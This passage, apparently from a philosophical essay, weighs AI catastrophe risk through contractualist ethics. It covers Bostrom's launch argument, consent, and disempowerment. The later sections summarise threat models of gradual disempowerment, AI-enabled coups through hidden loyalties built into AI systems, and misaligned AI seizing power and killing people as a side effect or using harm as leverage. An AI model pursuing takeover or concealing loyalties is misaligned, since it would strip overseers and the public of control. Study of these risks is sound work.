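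Häggström's second objection, which does concern people alive today, is that Bostrom measures how long and how well they would live, not what they want. If asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, Häggström thinks, an average person would not say 95 per cent or even 1 per cent but would think the question mad. This is a plausible guess, not a survey result. Overruling her on the grounds that she misunderstands her own interests would be paternalism of a kind Häggström opposes, though he does not oppose all paternalism.

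Readers who discussed the paper online made a similar point, that people want their children to flourish, the world to continue and life around them to remain understandable, and that Bostrom's measure leaves out most of this. He answered that concern for one's children favours a later launch, but concern for one's parents favours an earlier one. In the paper he suggests that the two may roughly cancel. He also said that he does not think morality is only about the interests of existing people, and that he studied those interests separately as one part of a more complicated view.

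Contractualists count only a person's own reasons, so some of these wishes may not support a complaint. Endörfer lists personal relationships among the things people normally have reason to care about, so a mother can object that a launch might kill her children and end her relationship with them. A wish that humanity continue for a million years is harder to turn into a complaint on her own behalf.

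Another reader compared two launches. In the first, there is a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies, and otherwise everyone lives for 1,400 years. The second is certain to kill a random 97 per cent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years each. Every person's prospects are the same in both, but the second is plainly mass murder, and the reader thought this should make us doubt the first. Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that he never meant it to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He also said that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the second launch would produce extreme inequality between survivors and victims.

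Non-aggregationists can explain part of the difference. On the ex post view, the victims of the second launch have complaints against certain death, while everyone's complaint against the first is discounted to 97 per cent. This gap is too small to make one launch murder and the other a reasonable gamble. On the ex ante view, there is no gap. Anyone who finds the second launch monstrous should probably find the first nearly as bad, which suggests that better prospects are not enough to justify killing people.

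Bostrom does consider ways to lengthen life without superintelligence, though others complained that he had neglected them. He says that if we became confident that ageing would soon slow by 90 per cent, waiting 50 years would lead to no more deaths than waiting under ten years does now. But he does not estimate how likely this is. If a 25-year-old has an even chance of reaching 1,400 years through ordinary medical progress, she can expect about 730 years without any launch, and the highest risk worth taking for her falls from about 96 per cent to 48 per cent. An 85-year-old would gain little from such progress, because it would probably come too late, so this possibility widens the disagreement between them.

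### Consent

Bostrom's comparison with surgery raises a difficulty for his own argument. A surgeon who is sure an operation would lengthen a patient's life still has to ask for consent, and the patient may refuse for a reason the surgeon thinks poor. If one operation were performed on eight billion patients at once, nobody could refuse for herself. Häggström finds it telling that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

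Frick's doctor, who gave each child the vaccine that was best for her, did not face this problem, because young children cannot decide for themselves and all of them would have died without a vaccine. Most of the people exposed to AI are adults who could be asked for their consent, and waiting is usually a real alternative.

Häggström does not think that every individual must consent, because that requirement would give each person a veto and stop almost every large project, including many that made people richer. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that anything less should not be called informed consent, because it leaves individuals unable to opt out. Häggström asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In his later essay, he suggests that we should expect at least the approval of a solid majority of the world's population.

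A vote would still leave a problem for someone who thinks in terms of individual complaints. If 60 per cent of people vote to launch, the other 40 per cent have not agreed to risk their lives, and if the majority votes to wait, some old people who voted to launch will die waiting. The two groups are not in quite the same position, because an 85-year-old may gamble with her own life but has no obvious right to gamble with her neighbour's. A government that stopped a surgeon from operating on a willing patient would wrong the patient, but not if the operation had a one-in-five chance of killing everyone else in the hospital. A vote at least gives the neighbour a say, which a company deciding alone would not.

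### Different attitudes to risk

People would disagree about the gamble even if they agreed on the probabilities. Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin toss that might double their remaining years or kill them immediately. He therefore counts each extra year as worth slightly less than the one before, using a standard curve from health economics. In the simple choice between 40 years and 1,400, this lowers the highest acceptable risk of death only from 97 to about 93 per cent.

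Some people are far more cautious. If someone values a 1,400-year life k times as much as a 40-year one, the highest risk they should accept is 1 − 1/k. For someone who values every year equally, k is 35 and the limit is about 97 per cent. The limit is 50 per cent for someone who would find the very long life only twice as good, and about 17 per cent for someone who would find it only a fifth better. At a risk of 20 per cent, the first two should want a launch and the third should not, though none of them is mistaken about the facts.

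A contractualist might reply that what matters is the reasons people in a given position normally have, not each person's temperament. But people quite normally refuse to gamble with their lives, even at good odds. If such caution is reasonable, a cautious person can reasonably reject a principle that lets others take the gamble for her. The principle would have to limit the risk to a level she could accept, which is much lower than the figures in Bostrom's tables. An equally reasonable 85-year-old may answer that caution takes away her only chance. Her complaint is strongest if safety research is making little progress, because then nobody gains much from waiting.

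### Nobody can compensate the dead

When a risky activity benefits most people, the people who run it can often make amends to the few it harms. Endörfer compares two schemes for people under a flight path who each have a one-in-a-million chance of an injury like Jeb's. One pays $500,000 to anyone who is hurt, which he assumes fully makes up for the injury. The other pays everyone 50 cents in advance and nothing later. Both are worth 50 cents to each person in expectation, so the ex ante view gives a risk-neutral person no reason to reject the second. Endörfer finds it callous to tell a man who has lost his arm that he has already been paid his 50 cents.

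He considers the reply that cautious people would insist on the larger payment. He thinks a large enough advance payment, perhaps $10,000, would satisfy anyone with a normal level of caution, and that the ex ante view therefore still cannot explain why Jeb is owed proper compensation.

Only the callous scheme is possible for an AI catastrophe. Endörfer regards death as a harm that nothing can compensate, and an extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. A developer could at most pay people beforehand. At the official American value of $100,000 for a 1 per cent risk of death, paying the whole US population would cost about $33 trillion, more than a year of US GDP. No company could pay that, and the people it paid might die before they could spend much of the money.

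Endörfer thinks that when compensation is impossible, an ex post contractualist should forbid an activity that is almost certain to kill someone, unless stopping it would lead to more deaths. This rule would not cover a 5 per cent risk of extinction, because probably nobody would die. He leaves open how to discount such risks. The developer's best defence is therefore to promise longer lives to the people it endangers. That promise gives a 25-year-old no reason to accept a 20 per cent risk today if ten years of safety research would bring it down to 5 per cent.

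## Catastrophes that people survive

Some AI catastrophes would leave billions of people alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing all meaningful influence over the future of civilisation, with no realistic way of getting it back. People might survive this, and might even be rich. Handing work to machines doesn't count as disempowerment as long as people can still take the work back.

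A living person's complaint against a catastrophe she would survive depends on the life she would have afterward. She might live comfortably but have no say in how society runs. She might be ruled by a few people who control powerful AI. Or she might suffer for as long as she lived.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system trying to seize it. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on them. Labour has earned about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and states need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Once AI can do this work better and more cheaply, a firm that keeps people in charge will lose business to one that doesn't. A government funded by taxes on AI companies will have less reason to educate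 its citizens or listen to them. Something similar already happens in rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their people.

A remedy in one area can weaken people in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they now rely on the government for income and have less leverage over it because it does not depend on them.

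Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two stages. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous while their share of economic and political influence shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The second stage could end in extinction. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that kills everyone, with the last survivors most likely dying between 2040 and 2050. A person who expects that outcome has a complaint about death, so the risk counts towards her exposure, q.

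In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. Every feedback loop in them makes matters worse, but in the past people have noticed what a technology was doing to them, organized and changed its course. He also thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before it arrives. If he is right, people alive today are less likely to lose power quietly and more likely to live through serious conflict. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate the first objection. They think countries that refuse to automate may fall behind those that do, and that governments with AI surveillance could stop protests before they grow. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether people resist early enough.

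### A comfortable life without a say

If disempowerment stops at the relative stage and everyone is richer and healthier than today, a living person may have no complaint about her expected well-being. But Scanlon lets people reject principles for any personal reason, which Rethink Priorities notes includes reasons based on a person's status as well as her well-being. She can therefore object to losing her say even if she lives well without it.

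It is harder to explain how much a survivor has lost. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has never had a single seat of authority or an agreed set of goals. Its goals emerge as billions of people interact, so its control is a collective capacity to set and change goals. No individual has ever held more than a tiny part of that capacity, and one vote in an electorate of 100 million almost never decides the result. Humanity's loss would be enormous, but a non-aggregationist can't attribute it to any one person, just as she can't attribute three thousand years of missed football, added up across all viewers, to any one viewer.

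Some of the loss falls within a single life. When a country lets only men vote, each woman has a strong complaint, even though her vote would have changed no result, because the law ranks her below her male neighbours. This complaint is weaker if everyone loses influence to AI systems together, since nobody then ranks below a neighbour, but people would still live under rules that none of them could challenge.

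A comfortable person would also lose her security. If nobody needs her work, taxes or cooperation, she has nothing to bargain with if her treatment gets worse. If she had a 1 per cent chance of falling into poverty each year, her chance over 40 years would be about 33 per cent. This complaint is about well-being, and it may be the strongest one she has.

Someone who survives an AI catastrophe might never feel any loss. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural disempowerment is hidden from the people it affects, because their culture forms the preferences by which they judge that culture. If AI gradually changed what people found worth protecting, they would see this as a change of taste. A contractualist can say that a survivor has a complaint even if she never objects. But culture has always shaped people's values, so a change in her values is not enough to justify a complaint. Her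 complaint is stronger if AI systems changed her values by exploiting her weaknesses instead of giving her reasons.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, provides some early evidence about individuals. It found users who treated the assistant as an authority, and assistants that wrote complete scripts for personal decisions, which users then seemed to follow word for word. Someone who asks for such a script has little to complain about, unless the company designed the assistant to make her dependent on it.

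Defenders of limited aggregation would test whether losing one's say is relevant to someone else's death by asking whether a person may let a stranger die to avoid that loss. If a woman could save a drowning man only by giving up her vote for life, she probably ought to save him. Her complaint would then be irrelevant to his, and eight billion complaints like hers would not outweigh one dying patient. Even Francis's version of the test, which lets tiny risks of death count, would exclude these complaints because it compares the harms themselves. But nobody has to accept lifelong servitude to save a stranger, so a complaint about losing control over one's own life would be relevant.

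The comparison with one woman's vote may be unfair, because she would still live in a democracy that other people's votes protect. If everybody loses influence, she loses that protection too. But then her complaint rests mostly on the danger to her security, and its strength depends on how likely she is to be treated badly.

### Rule by a small group

AI could also do exactly what its operators want and still leave nearly everyone powerless. *AI-enabled coups*, by the research group Forethought, argues that a few people, or even one, could use very capable AI to seize a country, including an established democracy. The people most likely to do this are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. The paper gives three reasons for concern: leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to them, someone could build hidden loyalties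 into systems that others trust, and a few people could keep the strongest capabilities for themselves.

Today a dictator needs people to fight and govern for him, and they can refuse. A ruler with an AI army and civil service would not face that constraint. His subjects could object to their status more strongly than they could if everyone had lost influence together, because he and his friends would rank above everyone else. They could also object to the danger, since even a kind ruler could imprison any of them at will, and his successor might be cruel.

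Contractualism can easily explain what is wrong with such a coup. The man who wants to seize power can complain only that he would not get to rule, which is much weaker than the complaint of someone he would imprison. It is harder to say what a donor or government should give up to prevent a coup, because then the competing complaint may come from an untreated patient or a child without a bed net.

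### People who already have little power

Some people have less influence to lose than others. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Suppose a 30-year-old in one of these countries has 50 years left to live and a 30 per cent chance of gaining free elections after 25 years. She would lose 7.5 years of voting on average, while a citizen of a secure democracy with the same life expectancy would lose 50. Her complaint about the vote is less than a sixth as strong. A strict pairwise comparison would give priority to the person who had the most power to begin with.

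People without a vote can still have some power, because a dictator who needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers can't treat all of them as he likes. According to Kulveit and colleagues, autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped to turn both into democracies two generations later. Someone with no vote and no savings may have nothing to bargain with except her labour. If AI makes that labour worthless, she could lose her livelihood, while a shareholder in a rich democracy could live on dividends. Her complaint about politics would then be weaker than the shareholder's, but her complaint about survival would probably be stronger.

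If disempowerment were comfortable, some very poor people might welcome it. A woman living on less than $3 a day could reasonably trade what little influence she has for secure food and medicine, and she might complain if others prevented the trade. But she would need good reason to think that the comfort would reach her and last.

### Permanence and one lifetime

Anyone who cares equally about people at all times would consider permanent disempowerment far worse than a century of it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* addresses such altruists when it argues that the values, institutions and distribution of power that take hold this century could last for an astronomically long time.

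A living person can complain only about the years they would spend under the arrangement. If it were complete by 2050, someone who is 40 in 2026 would live under it for about 18 years on average, a five-year-old for about 50, and a 75-year-old for almost none. Their lives would be the same whether it lasted another century or a million years. Nearly all the added loss from its being permanent would fall on people not yet born.

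Permanence matters to the living in one respect, because it removes any hope of recovery in their lifetimes. A 25-year-old who expects a dictatorship to fall within ten years has a much weaker complaint than one who knows it will outlast her. The second may also object that it would rule her children, but that extends her complaint by only a generation or two. If AI slowed ageing as much as Bostrom thinks it could, she might live under the dictatorship for centuries and bear a far larger share of the loss herself.

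### When disempowerment is five times as likely as extinction

Suppose extinction has a 1 per cent chance of happening and disempowerment that everyone survives has a 5 per cent chance. These figures are invented, since the largest surveys of researchers ask about the two together. A measure that removed a tenth of each risk would lower a person's chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000 and her chance of disempowerment by 5 in 1,000. Let d be how bad disempowerment would be for her as a fraction of death, with L again what she would lose by dying. On the ex ante view, her two complaints are equally strong if

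0.005 × d × L = 0.001 × L,

so d = 0.2. Disempowerment has to be a fifth as bad as death.

For someone with 40 years left, that is as bad as losing eight of them. She might well give up eight years to escape a brutal ruler, but few people would give up that much to keep the vote if they would live well either way. Billions of people live without free elections now, and most of them probably would not trade a fifth of their remaining lives for the vote alone. The values of d in the table are guesses.

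| Outcome | How bad it is, as a fraction of death (d) | Complaint against it, beside the complaint against extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable life without a say | 5% | A quarter as strong |
| Break-even point | 20% | Equal |
| Harsh rule by a small group | 50% | 2.5 times as strong |
| Suffering twice as bad as death | 200% | 10 times as strong |

The break-even point rises if disempowerment comes later. Suppose a person has 50 years left to live, and that extinction would come in 10 years or disempowerment in 30. She would lose 40 years of life to extinction but would live only 20 years without influence, so each of those 20 years would have to be 40 per cent worse than it would otherwise have been.

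It also rises if the measure reduces extinction risk by a larger proportion than disempowerment risk. Kulveit and colleagues stress that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. If technical research removed a tenth of the extinction risk but only a hundredth of the disempowerment risk, the reductions would be 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. Disempowerment would then have to be twice as bad as death for her complaint about it to be as strong.

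Disempowerment that begins with a violent takeover is much worse, because many people would not survive it. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which the organisation calls low-effort and very speculative, guesses that if misaligned AI seized power, there would be about a 25 per cent chance of extinction, and on average about half of all living people would die. The AI's industrial expansion would kill everyone as a side effect unless the AI had some motive to keep people alive. Redwood Research thinks even a slight motive would usually be enough, since sparing humanity would probably take less than a billionth of the resources AI could eventually reach. It puts the chance of such a motive at about 85 per cent. One reader who accepted the outline of the argument put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

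On Redwood Research's figures, humanity is three times as likely to survive a takeover as to die out, but about 35 per cent of people die even when humanity survives, so any one person is about as likely to die as to live. For someone who does not know whether she would be among that 35 per cent, a takeover that humanity survives is at least 35 per cent as bad as death, even if survivors lose nothing else. In the example, disempowerment was five times as likely as extinction, so it had to be only one-fifth as bad for the complaints against each to be equally strong. Here the ratio is three to one, so the threshold is one-third, which 35 per cent slightly exceeds. Her complaint against a takeover that humanity survives is therefore at least as strong as her complaint against extinction.

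### Fates worse than death

Redwood Research thinks it is unlikely but possible that AI systems would actively want to harm people. Training might leave a system with strange preferences about humans, or somebody might threaten to hurt people as leverage, and either could lead to outcomes worse for a person than dying.

Rethink Priorities asks how much a contractualist should worry about such a fate. In its example, we can help only one of two people. We can reduce A's chance of suffering 50 years of torture and then death from 0.0002 to 0.0001, or reduce B's chance of dying now from 0.2 to 0.1. B's risk would fall by 1,000 times as much, but Fischer and his co-author find it plausible that A has the stronger claim.

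If only expected well-being counts, A's claim is stronger only if the torture is more than 1,000 times as bad as dying now. If A and B would each otherwise have 50 good years, the torture would have to be worse for A than losing 50,000 good years, so each day of it would have to cancel out nearly three. To test this, a person can imagine that she will die unless she accepts a one-in-1,000 chance of the torture. If she would accept, the torture is no more than 1,000 times as bad for her as death.

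Fischer and his co-author add that A could also win on versions of the ex ante view that give priority to people with poor prospects. But this priority helps A only if A already has the stronger complaint without it. B's chance of death is 1,000 times A's chance of torture, so A has the worse prospects only if the torture is more than 1,000 times as bad as death. Priority based on how lives actually turn out would help A more, since a life that ends in 50 years of torture is about as bad as a life could be.

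They still doubt that the comparison favours work to prevent such suffering, because the real probabilities may be far lower. AI would have to be misaligned in a very specific way, gain a great deal of power and be able to cause suffering vastly worse than death. Suppose the chance of the torture is a hundredth of the chance of extinction and falls in proportion to it. In the earlier example, $1 billion of safety work lowers each person's risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000, so it would lower their risk of torture by one in a million. A net lowers its recipient's risk of death by 1 in 1,000, which is 1,000 times as much. For a $5,000 gift to safety work to match the net, the torture would have to be 200 million times as bad as death.

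Fischer and his co-author also think contractualists may ignore a small enough probability, however terrible the harm. Contractualists discount harms to work out what people can justify to each other, and need not accept every trade-off that expected value implies. If they did, an outlandish threat could always outweigh a sick child, provided the threatened suffering were bad enough. But Fischer and his co-author do not say how small the probability must be. In their own example, they assume that a reduction of 1 in 10,000 still counts.

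Finally, they imagine a donor who tells a child that he did not protect her from malaria because he wanted to slightly reduce an extremely small chance that AI would torture future people. The excuse sounds strained partly because it is about future people. If the danger could come in her lifetime, reducing it would protect her too, but on the figures above a bed net would do more for her unless the torture were at least 1,000 times as bad as death.
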